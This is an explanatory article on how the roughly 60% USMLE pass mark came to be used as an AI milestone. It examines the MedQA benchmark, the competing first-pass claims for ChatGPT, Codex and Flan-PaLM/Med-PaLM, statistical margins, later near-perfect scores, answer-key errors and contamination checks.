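# The 60% Pass Mark on the US Medical Licensing Exam as an AI Milestone

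## The licensing exam, its pass mark and the MedQA questions

*Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In January 2023, the news site MedPage Today ran the headline "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam".

The pass mark is about 60% of questions correct, according to the exam organisers' guidance to candidates. Google's researchers used the same figure for their medical model Med-PaLM, but they tested the model on MedQA, a public collection of mostly practice questions from other publishers.

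### The three Steps

Passing the USMLE is one of several conditions for a doctor's licence to practise in the United States. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards sponsor the exam. It has three parts, called Step 1, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) and Step 3.

Under the eligibility rules in USMLE (2025), students and graduates of accredited US medical schools can take Steps 1 and 2 CK, whether their school grants the MD or the DO, the parallel osteopathic degree. Students and graduates of foreign schools can also take them if they and their school meet certain conditions. Step 3 is only for people who have passed the earlier Steps.

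The three Steps described in USMLE (2024) follow a doctor's progress towards working unsupervised. Step 1 covers the sciences that underlie medicine, especially the mechanisms of health, disease and treatment. Step 2 CK covers the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. According to USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026), a sample of the form candidates receive, 40 to 50% of Step 2 CK questions concern diagnosis and 35 to 45% concern management, meaning what to do next for the patient. Most of the rest concern ethics and patient safety. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice, above all the management of patients outside hospital.

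Steps 1 and 2 CK consist of multiple-choice questions, roughly 280 and 318 respectively. For Step 3, USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content* lists 412 multiple-choice questions over two days, followed by 13 computer-based case simulations, in which the candidate manages a patient on screen for at most 10 or 20 minutes each. The simulations count towards the Step 3 score and can decide whether someone passes, but their weight cannot exceed their share of the testing time. The percentage of multiple-choice questions that a person or language model answers correctly is therefore not a complete Step 3 result.

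### What "approximately 60%" means

The pass mark is a fixed level of proficiency. USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting* states that "no predetermined percentage of examinees will pass or fail", so if every candidate in a given year reached that level, all of them would pass.

The share of correct answers that corresponds to this level differs between Steps and between forms, which are versions of a Step with different selections of questions. A candidate of the same ability gets fewer questions right on a harder form, so fewer right answers are needed to reach the level. The USMLE adjusts for these differences statistically and reports results for Steps 2 CK and 3 on a scale from 1 to 300, which is not a percentage. The 60% figure appears in the guidance only as a rule of thumb: examinees "typically must answer approximately 60% of questions correctly".

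Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues at the NBME (2023), in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, call the 60% used in AI studies an approximate indicator of meeting the standard, because neither the score scale nor the standard is based on percent correct. A raw percentage needs statistical adjustment before it can be compared with the real pass mark.

A management committee sets the pass mark. Its members include practising physicians, medical school faculty, people with state medical board experience, and members of the public, and they review the mark for each Step every three or four years. In December 2024 the committee reviewed Step 1 and left its pass mark unchanged. According to USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024), the committee had recommendations from panels of outside physicians and educators, who had met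 that autumn to judge what standard suited the exam's content. It also had surveys of licensing officials, residency directors, faculty and examinees, and data on performance trends and score precision.

Other recent reviews raised pass marks. The Step 3 mark rose from 198 to 200 in January 2024, and USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the Step 2 CK mark would rise from 214 to 218.

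Because USMLE scores are noisy, a single result close to the pass mark is weak evidence of which side the candidate belongs on. The USMLE's specimen report shows a candidate who scored 219, one point above the Step 2 CK minimum. If that candidate took the exam repeatedly with different questions on the same content, about two thirds of the scores would fall between 211 and 227.

The table combines the minimum scores in USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* with the latest pass rates for first-time takers in USMLE's *Performance Data*. The rates for Steps 1 and 3 cover 2025. Those for Step 2 CK cover July 2024 to June 2025, the last year under the old pass mark of 214.

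| Exam | Minimum score | US MD schools | US DO schools | Non-US schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Pass/fail only (196 on the former scale) | 93% | 89% | 75% |
| Step 2 CK | 218 | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Step 3 | 200 | 96% | 97% | 88% |

People who have failed before are much less likely to pass than first-time takers. On Step 1 in 2025, examinees from US MD schools passed on 71% of repeat attempts, and those from schools outside the United States passed on 54%.

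### How far the average examinee is above the pass mark

Given these pass rates, 60% is very unlikely to be a typical score. The typical percentage of correct answers is harder to determine because the USMLE does not explain in detail how it converts correct answers into a three-digit score.

The most useful published figures come from *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests* (Raymond, Stevens and Bucak, 2018), a study of how many distractors, or wrong options, a question needs. It analysed 840 five-option questions from four forms of "an examination for physician licensure", with about 1,200 examinees per form. Average scores on the four forms ranged from 73.4% to 74.8% correct, with standard deviations of 8.3 to 8.9 percentage points.

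If the mean is 74% and the standard deviation is 8.6 points, a score of 60% is about 1.6 standard deviations below average ((74 − 60) / 8.6). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one examinee in twenty would score lower.

Applying this to the USMLE is an inference, because Raymond and colleagues do not name their exam. The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated*, a post on a blog critical of how residency programmes use the scores, argues that it must be Step 2 CK. Raymond and colleagues work at the NBME, and their forms have approximately 320 questions, about the length of Step 2 CK. The identification seems sound but is unconfirmed. The post then maps the percentages onto the three-digit scale and estimates that a candidate at that time needed about 57% correct to pass.

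Official figures are roughly consistent with this. First-time takers from US and Canadian MD schools now average 250 on Step 2 CK, with a standard deviation of 15, so the minimum passing score of 218 is about 2.1 standard deviations below their mean. Based on the percentages from Raymond and colleagues, that distance would correspond to roughly 56% correct. This estimate is loose because it combines recent candidates' scores with data from 2018 or earlier and assumes that the spread of scores has stayed the same. Still, "approximately 60%" seems to be a fair description of the pass mark and, if anything, a little high.

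The Sheriff of Sodium reports that faculty members of the kind who help to set the pass mark scored 67% on a block of Step 2 CK questions under exam conditions. If that is right, experienced doctors can score below the average student, who has spent months preparing. A model that scores 60% has matched a candidate who only just passes, and is still about 14 points below the average one.

### How MedQA was built

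Live USMLE questions are secret, and Yaneva and colleagues point out that none of the AI systems in the early studies had been given an actual exam. The researchers had to use substitutes. One was the few hundred sample questions that the USMLE publishes for candidates, and the other was MedQA, a far larger set.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have*, using licensing-exam questions for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. They meant it as a hard test for question-answering software, which already did well on general reading exercises and school-level science. The 12,723 questions in the English part come from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Two of the three web addresses the paper lists are pages for Step 1.

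Jin and colleagues describe the material as a mixture of real and mock exam questions. Yaneva and colleagues say that MedQA contains public USMLE sample questions, but that the "vast majority" of its questions come from preparation sites. MedQA pools questions for different Steps, and the paper gives no breakdown, so a MedQA score cannot be read as a score on any particular Step.

After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues split the questions at random into 10,178 for training a system, 1,272 for tuning it and 1,273 for the final test. The percentages in later headlines are scores on those 1,273 questions. To stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law, the researchers also shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four.

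A typical question is a paragraph about a patient. In one example from the paper, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the correct answer is chlamydia. Of 100 English questions that the team sampled, 98 described a patient case and the other two asked for an isolated fact.

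Many questions also require the solver to work out an unstated diagnosis and then choose a treatment or test based on it.

The software of 2020 could not do this. Jin and colleagues gave their systems 18 medical textbooks to search, and two medically qualified annotators judged that the books held enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. The best system retrieved passages from the books and passed them to BioBERT-Large, a language model with extra training on biomedical papers. It scored 36.7%, where guessing would score 25%. A search engine that picked the option with the best-matching passages scored 36.1%, so the language model added almost nothing. Poor retrieval caused much of the trouble. For 68 of 100 sampled questions, the top 25 passages contained no useful evidence.

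### Carrying the 60% line over to MedQA

The MedQA paper reports no human score and proposes no pass mark. Jin and colleagues say they left out a human score because examinees vary so widely, with the best students getting almost full marks and weaker ones failing. Nobody had set a standard for the MedQA questions when researchers later applied the 60% line, which came from the USMLE's guidance to its own candidates.

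The exam's organisers objected in February 2023, noting that MedQA draws on third-party preparation material and that the studies had left out pictures, heart sounds and case simulations (USMLE, 2023). They found "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass the Steps, though they expected the models to improve dramatically. Yaneva and colleagues point out that MedQA questions may be harder or easier than those on a real form, and without knowing which, one cannot say what percentage on MedQA corresponds to a pass.

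The organisers have an obvious interest in protecting their exam, but their objection holds regardless. But commercial practice questions could well be harder than the real exam's, in which case 60% on MedQA would represent more than a bare pass.

Deleting one of the five answer options raises the score an examinee can get by guessing. Suppose an examinee knows the answers to half the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. With five options, one guess in five succeeds on average, and the score is 50 + 50/5 = 60%. With four options, one guess in four succeeds, and the score rises to 50 + 50/4 = 62.5%. Scoring 60% therefore requires knowing half the answers on a five-option test but only about 47% of them on a four-option test.

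Real examinees seldom guess blindly. For a more realistic check, Raymond and colleagues took their licensing-exam data, deleted one distractor at random from each question, and randomly reassigned everyone who had chosen it to one of the four remaining options. The average score rose from 74.3% to 75.9%. On average, a quarter of the wrong answers are reassigned and a quarter of those become correct, so the gain is a sixteenth of the share of wrong answers. Someone at 60%, with 40% wrong, would again gain 2.5 points. The examinees in the data gained less because they had fewer wrong answers.

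An advantage of 2.5 points is small compared with the roughly 14 points between the pass mark and the average examinee's score. But one of the first language models to pass 60% on MedQA did so by less than 2.5 points.

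## Who passed 60% first: ChatGPT, Codex and Med-PaLM

Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on computer code, scored 60.2% on MedQA. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) described this as "virtually passing the USMLE by 0.2% points". Two other groups announced similar results at about the same time, and both claimed to be first.

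Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT was the "first to achieve this benchmark" and called the result "a notable milestone in AI maturation". Google makes the same claim for its own model, describing it on Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page as "the first AI system to surpass the pass mark".

There was reason to think ChatGPT was an advance on earlier models. The earlier scores that Kung and colleagues cite, all on MedQA, run from 36.7% to about 50%. PubMedGPT, a Stanford model trained only on biomedical literature, had just reached 50.3%. ChatGPT appeared to do better with no specialised medical training, although Kung's group conceded that it had answered different questions.

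### The dates

ChatGPT had been public for 20 days when Kung and colleagues posted their preprint on 20 December 2022. They listed ChatGPT as the third author and credited it with helping to write several sections. The journal version, published in February 2023, lists only human authors.

Google's preprint followed on 26 December, according to the reference list in Yaneva and colleagues. The date of the Codex result is less certain. Liévin and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2022, without the Codex result. They date the second version, which added it, to December 2022, but Yaneva's reference list gives 24 January 2023 for the same preprint. The group may have finished the second version in December and put it online in January.

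Google's researchers do not seem to have known about the Codex score. They cite the Liévin paper for its work with an older model and name PubMedGPT's 50.3% as the best previous result on MedQA. This fits with the Codex score being posted in January or very late in December, but it doesn't show which result came first.

### What ChatGPT scored on the official sample questions

Kung and colleagues started with 376 sample questions that the USMLE had released in June 2022, after the cutoff for ChatGPT's training data. They removed every question with an image or graph, since ChatGPT could read only text, and reported that 350 remained. Their counts for the three Steps (119, 102 and 122) add up to only 343. The 102 for Step 2 CK is probably a misprint for 109, which would bring the total to 350 and fit the reported scores. For example, 59 correct answers out of 109 gives the reported 54.1%,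 but no whole number out of 102 does.

The team put each question to ChatGPT in three formats, with a new chat each time:

- open-ended, with the answer options removed and a prompt such as a request for the diagnosis;
- multiple choice, in the exam's own wording;
- multiple choice with a request to justify the choice and reject the other options.

Two physicians independently graded every reply as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled the 21 cases where they disagreed. In the multiple-choice formats, a reply was indeterminate if it chose none of the listed options or said there was too little information to decide. In the open-ended format, a reply was indeterminate if it was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, which included generic advice.

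Kung's group then calculated each score twice, once leaving the indeterminate replies out of the total and once counting them as incorrect.

| Format | Step | Indeterminate replies dropped | Indeterminate replies counted as not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Step 1 | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| Open-ended | Step 2 CK | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Open-ended | Step 3 | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| Exam wording | Step 1 | 55.8% | 36.1% |
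| Exam wording | Step 2 CK | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Exam wording | Step 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% |
| With justification | Step 1 | 64.5% | 41.2% |
| With justification | Step 2 CK | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| With justification | Step 3 | 65.2% | 59.8% |

Six of the nine scores are above 60% if the indeterminate replies are dropped. Only one is if they count as not correct.

Whether to count questions without a usable answer matters most on Step 1. When the questions were in the exam's own wording, the percentages imply that ChatGPT got 43 right and 34 wrong, and gave no usable answer to the other 42. Dropping those 42 raises its score from 43 out of 119 to 43 out of 77. But the USMLE marks unanswered questions as incorrect, as Yaneva and colleagues point out. By that rule, ChatGPT scored below 60% on all three Steps in the exam's own wording, with 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%.

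ChatGPT left 42 Step 1 questions unanswered, where a human candidate would have guessed. With five options per question, guessing would have added about eight correct answers and raised the score to roughly 43%. That is still below the 60% pass mark, so the unanswered questions only partly explain the failure.

The only score above 60% under the exam's rule, 61.5% on Step 3, comes from the open-ended format. USMLE candidates do not answer questions in that format, and the 60% rule of thumb was not made for it. Answering without options is arguably harder, but the score also depends on a physician's opinion of whether a free-text reply is specific and clinically sound.

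The percentage calculated without the indeterminate replies shows how often ChatGPT is right when it gives a definite answer. That is worth knowing about a tool that a doctor might consult, but it isn't an exam score.

Kung and colleagues weakened their claim about ChatGPT between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint, which used 305 questions, described ChatGPT as "comfortably within the passing range", although none of its nine scores exceeded 60% when indeterminate replies were counted. The journal version, published in February 2023, reported slightly higher scores in most cases but said that ChatGPT "approaches" the passing range.

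### Two other tests of ChatGPT

In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT on official sample questions for Steps 1 and 2 CK, and on 100 questions for each Step from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. ChatGPT scored 64.4% on the official questions for Step 1 and 57.8% on those for Step 2 CK. It scored 44% on the AMBOSS questions for Step 1 and 42% on those for Step 2 CK.

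Only one of the four scores is above 60%, so Gilson's group was generous in concluding from it that ChatGPT had reached a passing score for a third-year medical student. Their comparison with InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, is better evidence of progress. InstructGPT scored 51.7% on the same official questions for Step 1 and 52.9% on those for Step 2 CK, about 13 and 5 points below ChatGPT.

AMBOSS is one of the three websites that supplied MedQA's questions, so the AMBOSS scores also suggest how hard MedQA is. ChatGPT scored 44% on the AMBOSS questions for Step 1, 20 points lower than on the official ones, but this still put it at the 30th percentile of AMBOSS users. If the rest of MedQA resembles this sample, 60% is harder to reach on MedQA than on the official questions.

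The exam's own researchers ran the most careful test. Between 20 February and 19 March 2023, Yaneva and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 377 sample questions then on the USMLE website, three times each. They included questions with images but left out the images. They counted a reply as correct only if it named the right option and no other.

ChatGPT scored between 61% and 64% on Step 1 in the three runs, and between 68% and 72% on Step 2 CK. On Step 3 the runs gave 59.1%, 58.4% and 63.5%. (Yaneva's group write that only one run fell below 60%, but their table of results has two. Only one did when they left out the questions with images.)

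ChatGPT was right in some runs and wrong in others on 76 of the 377 questions (20%), so a single run is a noisy measurement. A student who retook the same exam might also change a few answers.

The team used these results to estimate how much the earlier studies had gained by removing image questions. The removal raised ChatGPT's score by about four to six points on Step 1 but made almost no difference on Step 2 CK, where few questions have images. ChatGPT was especially weak in the subject area covering biostatistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, where it answered about a third of the questions correctly, compared with two thirds of the rest.

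Yaneva and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's performance "appears consistent with" passing Steps 1 and 2 CK, because the sample questions for those Steps are about as hard as those on a real form. The Step 3 samples are noticeably easier, so they expected at least two of the three Step 3 runs to fall below 60% on a real form. The Step 3 runs also did not include the case simulations. They stressed that ChatGPT did far worse than a typical examinee.

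The large differences between the three groups' Step 1 results are hard to explain. On questions in the exam's wording, with image questions excluded, ChatGPT scored 36% for Kung's group, 64% for Gilson's and 67 to 70% for Yaneva's, though the material was largely the same. The gap comes mostly from replies that committed to no answer, which made up about a third of Kung's Step 1 results. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT regularly, which may be part of the reason. In any case, the low score is a poor guide to the ChatGPT that people were using by March 2023.

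### Codex and the vote of 100 answers

Liévin and colleagues tested Codex on the 1,273 test questions in MedQA. They showed it five example questions with worked explanations, followed by a test question, and had it write a chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning that ends in an answer. They did this 100 times for each question, with some randomness in word selection so that the chains differed.

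The answer that most chains reached became the final one. This is called self-consistency. Each option's score is the share of chains that chose it:

score of an option = (number of chains that end in that option) / 100

If 45 chains end in A, 30 in B, 15 in C and 10 in D, the system answers A, even though most chains ended in a different answer. The method helps when the wrong chains are spread across several answers, but not when the model makes the same mistake in most of them.

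Voting mattered a great deal, and Liévin's group found that accuracy rose as they added more reasoning chains. Without examples, Codex scored 52.9%, and the group's best result with InstructGPT was 53.1%, from combining 12 predictions.

It seems fair to count a pass by majority vote, even though a human candidate gets only one attempt at each question, because the vote doesn't use the correct answers and anyone could run the same procedure on a new exam. But the 60.2% is the score for Codex with five examples and a vote over 100 samples. Someone who asked Codex a medical question once would have got a worse answer on average.

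### Flan-PaLM scored the 67.6%, not Med-PaLM

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on the same four-option questions, about 17 points above PubMedGPT. Flan-PaLM was a general-purpose language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was a version of Google's PaLM that had been trained further to follow instructions.

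Google developed Med-PaLM afterwards because Flan-PaLM's written answers to patients' questions had serious gaps. It adapted Flan-PaLM using 40 example answers that clinicians had written or approved. Singhal and colleagues state that their analysis of exam questions concerns Flan-PaLM, and the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), repeats this. Nevertheless, Google Research credits Med-PaLM with the 67.6% on its web page.

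The score usually given for Med-PaLM is 67.2%, but its origin is a little unclear. In an appendix to the preprint, Singhal and colleagues attribute it to a preliminary variant they had tuned on example questions from MedQA and three other multiple-choice datasets. In the journal version, they compare Med-PaLM with Flan-PaLM on multiple-choice questions and say that Med-PaLM was not trained on any of those datasets. Whichever account is right, the medical tuning didn't raise the exam score, and the pass was due to Flan-PaLM, the general model on which Med-PaLM was built.

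Voting again accounted for a large part of the result. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% with five examples in the prompt and a single direct answer, and the same with a single chain of thought. Taking the most common answer from 11 chains raised the score to 67.6%. Without voting, Flan-PaLM was therefore level with Codex after 100 votes.

Size mattered even more. With the same five examples and no voting, the 8-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM scored 35.4% and the 62-billion version 46.1%.

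Singhal and colleagues also tried having the system withhold an answer when its chains of reasoning disagreed too much. When it skipped the 45% of questions on which the chains agreed least, it answered up to 82.5% of the rest correctly. This is a useful comparison for Kung's results because it shows how much a score can rise when doubtful answers are excluded.

MedQA also has a version with five options, like most real USMLE questions of this kind. Flan-PaLM scored 62.0% on that version, 5.6 points lower than with four options. Blind guessing can explain only about two points of the difference. Presumably, the option deleted from the four-option version was often the wrong answer Flan-PaLM would have picked, and without it the model chose the right answer more often than chance. If a fifth option lowered Codex's score by as much, Codex would score about 55%.

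### How much of each margin could be luck

A test is a sample of the questions that examiners could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model has a true success rate p and the test has n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 60% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 1273), or about 2.7 percentage points. For the 119 Step 1 questions in Kung's study, it is about 8.8 points. The table shows the margins for the main results, calculated with each result's own score as p.

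| Model and test | Questions | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Step 1 samples, exam wording (Dec 2022) | 119 | 36.1% | 27–45% |
| ChatGPT, Step 3 samples, open-ended (Dec 2022) | 122 | 61.5% | 53–70% |
| ChatGPT, Step 1 samples, Gilson's test (Dec 2022) | 87 | 64.4% | 54–74% |
| ChatGPT, Step 2 CK samples, average of three runs (Feb–Mar 2023) | 120 | 70.0% | 62–78% |
| Codex, MedQA, four options | 1,273 | 60.2% | 57.5–62.9% |
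| Flan-PaLM, MedQA, four options | 1,273 | 67.6% | 65.0–70.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, MedQA, five options | 1,273 | 62.0% | 59.3–64.7% |

Codex's 60.2% corresponds to 766 correct answers, only two more than the 764 needed for 60%, so its result can't be distinguished from a narrow miss. Flan-PaLM's 67.6% can be, because its entire uncertainty range is well above 60%. On the five-option questions, however, Flan-PaLM's range also includes 60%.

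The official sample sets are too small to show whether a model that scores close to 60% would reliably pass that mark. On 119 questions, a model would need to score about 69% for its whole confidence interval to be above 60%. Of the ChatGPT results here, only the Step 2 CK score from Yaneva's test has an interval entirely above 60%.

These ranges reflect only chance variation in which questions were on the test, not the larger uncertainty about whether scoring 60% on MedQA is equivalent to passing the USMLE.

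### Who can claim what

Of the three groups, Kung and colleagues were the first with a firmly dated announcement, and they used official questions, an advantage over MedQA. But ChatGPT did not pass in their study if it is scored the way the USMLE scores candidates. The later test by Yaneva and colleagues supports the popular claim about ChatGPT much better, but it covers only Steps 1 and 2 CK.

Liévin and colleagues may have been the first to record a score above 60% on MedQA, if they had the Codex result before 26 December. That score was two questions above the pass mark, so it is better described as a tie with it.

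Google has the strongest claim to being first, because Flan-PaLM's 67.6% on MedQA's four-option questions was the first score on that test clearly above 60%. Med-PaLM got the credit because Google attached that name to the result.

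## From a pass to near-perfect scores, and what the scores measure

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, eleven weeks after its first preprint on Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM. The model scored 86.5% on MedQA. The average candidate seems to get about 74% on the real exam, so 60% is no longer a useful standard for a model this good. Such a score might reflect medical knowledge and an ability to reason about patients. But it might also reflect exposure to the questions during training, or skill at picking the most likely of four options.

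### How Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%

Singhal, Tu and colleagues built Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, which had a better mix of training text and a better balance between model size and amount of data (*Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, 2025). They then trained it further on medical questions with answers, including questions that patients ask and the training part of MedQA, which comes from the same preparation websites as the test. Med-PaLM 2 was therefore trained on the kind of question it would be tested on, much as students practise with a question bank.

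For the test itself, the team used a method they call ensemble refinement, which extends the voting used with Flan-PaLM:

1. The model writes 11 chains of thought for a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. It receives the question again with all 11 chains attached, and writes a new explanation and answer.
3. It repeats the second step until it has 33 new answers, and the most common one counts.

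In a plain vote, a good argument that appears in only two of the 11 chains will probably lose. With ensemble refinement, the model's input includes that argument, so the model can adopt it, but the method requires 44 pieces of reasoning per question.

Med-PaLM 2 scored 85.4% this way. The 86.5% comes from a separate version that Google fine-tuned only on MedQA and did not prepare to answer patients.

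OpenAI's GPT-4 reached the same level without medical fine-tuning or voting. Its first published MedQA score, on 20 March 2023, was 81.4%, with five example questions in the prompt. A score of 86.1% followed in April for GPT-4-base, the version before OpenAI trained the model to behave as an assistant. That is five questions fewer than Med-PaLM 2's best result, a difference within the test's margin of error of about two points. But GPT-4's training data is secret, so Singhal and colleagues could not check how many of the test questions were in it.

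### Scores in 2026

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested fourteen models on the full MedQA test set, and all of them scored above 60%. The lowest score was 67.5%, from Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. In 2022, Flan-PaLM had needed 540 billion parameters and a majority vote over several answers to each question to get about the same score. Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the highest score, 94.7%.

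MedQA now barely separates the best models. The top four were within 0.7 points of each other, and more than half of the questions (668 of 1,273) were so easy that all twelve models in the main analysis got them right.

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the leading models as better than human experts, because ten of the fourteen beat an "expert" score of 87%. The makers of MedQA reported no human score. Nananukul and Kejriwal took the 87% figure from the paper by Liévin and colleagues that reported the Codex result, and they don't say who the experts were or which questions they answered.

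A typical doctor would score below 87%. In the licensing-exam data from Raymond and colleagues, that score would be 1.5 standard deviations above average, which about one examinee in fifteen reaches. The faculty members in the Sheriff of Sodium's account scored 67%. If those comparisons carry over to MedQA, a model that scores 87% has matched a very well-prepared student.

### OpenEvidence and the perfect score

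OpenEvidence, a US company that makes a medical search tool for doctors, claimed the first AI score above 90% on the USMLE (OpenEvidence, 2023). In August 2025 it claimed a score of 100%, which Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Real exam questions are secret, so the company presumably used published ones.

Outside researchers got a lower score for OpenEvidence's product, 89.6% on 500 MedQA questions. In their *Nature Medicine* paper from June 2026, summarised in Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026), three general-purpose models beat the product on three medical benchmarks.

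The company replied that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski compared this reply with the company's own score of 100% the year before, and asked whether the company would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if its tool had done badly.

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on MedQA for a new model, Darwin. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly. On the same test, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

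Darwin beat Claude Fable 5 by two questions. If the questions are independent, a model with Claude Fable 5's success rate of 99.7% would answer all 660 correctly about 14% of the time (0.997⁶⁶⁰).

The choice of questions matters more. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, nearly twice the 660 that OpenEvidence used, and TechTarget doesn't explain how the company chose its questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, scored 94.7% on the full set. Sol may have scored higher because it is the stronger model, but the 660 questions could also include a smaller share of flawed ones.

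### Errors in the answer key

A cleaner selection would help because some of the official answers are doubtful, and a candidate who knows medicine loses marks on those questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for such questions among those that all twelve main models got wrong. There were 107 of these across MedQA and three other medical benchmarks, including 12 in MedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. The models may share a mistake, since they learn from much of the same text, but the answer key could also be wrong.

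They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys. It chose its own answer before judging the official one, and a second reviewer, under instructions to defend the key, re-examined every complaint. For 65 of the 107 questions the complaint stood:

- in 18 cases the official answer was wrong;
- in one it was out of date;
- in 22 another option was just as defensible;
- in 24 the question was ambiguous or flawed.

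The audit found no problems in 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve models had solved, but it upheld complaints about 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinician has checked these verdicts, and the paper doesn't break them down by benchmark.

If MedQA is typical of the four, about seven of its 12 universally missed questions are defective, and a random draw of 660 questions would contain three or four of those seven. Darwin could have matched the key on an ambiguous question by luck. To match a plainly wrong key, it would have had to give the wrong answer, either because it had memorised the key or because it had picked up question writers' habits. Alternatively, OpenEvidence may have used a corrected or filtered set, which would make its 100% incomparable with scores on the full test. Either way, the last few points on MedQA are a poor measure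 of medical ability.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

MedQA has been public since 2020, so it is reasonable to suspect contamination, meaning that a model's training text included test questions. The most direct check is to search that text, which usually only the developer can do.

Singhal and colleagues checked for overlap between the test questions and the training data of PaLM 2, the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. They counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or a run of at least 512 characters, appeared in a training document. Only 12 of the 1,273 test questions did. Med-PaLM 2 got 11 of those right (91.7%) and 85.3% of the others, so excluding the 12 lowers its score by about a tenth of a point. When the team shortened the run to 120 characters, the overlap rose to 11%, but accuracy on overlapping and other questions differed significantly in only one of the nine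 datasets examined.

This is good evidence that copied questions did not produce the 85.4%. It doesn't cover reworded versions, such as a forum post in which a student paraphrases a question and explains the answer. It also applies to only one model, from 2023.

For models whose training data is secret, Nananukul and Kejriwal used an indirect test in which they showed each model only the four answer options and asked it to write the question. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. On MedQA, Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 30% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 29%. On MedQA and two of the other benchmarks combined, the strongest models succeeded on about one question in four.

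The follow-up checks suggest that these reconstructions are mostly inference rather than memorisation. Someone who sees chlamydia and syphilis among the options can guess that the question concerns a sexually transmitted infection. Two raters (again Claude Opus 5.5) read 120 of the successful reconstructions, and both judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak, because the models had been instructed not to invent details about the patient.

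Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a better check for memorization, giving the models the first half of 180 MedQA questions and asking for the rest. When the prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact wording, only 10 of 2,160 completions came close to it, so the models rarely recited MedQA on request.

Models also stayed accurate on questions they could not rebuild, averaging 81.0% across the three benchmarks, against 88.4% on questions they could. Memory probably explains little of this gap, since easy questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that had rebuilt it were no more likely to answer it correctly.

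These tests don't prove that the models had not seen the questions. A model that can't write a question from its four options may still recognise the question when shown it, so its accuracy on such questions is weaker evidence against memorisation than it first appears. The tests do make it unlikely that word-for-word recall explains most of a 90% score.

### Taking the answer options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal also put the same questions to the twelve models without the answer options. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each free-text answer with the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% over three benchmarks, and from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA alone.

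Part of the fall is the loss of lucky guesses. A model that can produce the answer to 59.3% of the questions and guesses blindly at the others would score 59.3 + 40.7/4, or about 69.5%, when each question has four options. Guessing then explains about 10 of the 29 points lost on MedQA and leaves 18 or 19 unexplained.

The researchers' explanation is that the models eliminate implausible options or recognise the right one when they see it. They write that "nothing about the medical content changed" between the two tests, but removing the options does change the content of many questions. One question in their study, from a set of Indian entrance exams, asks for "the true statement" about a certain milk tooth, which has many correct answers if no options are given. Questions about the best next step for a patient have the same problem, because several steps may be reasonable and the options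 determine which ones are being compared.

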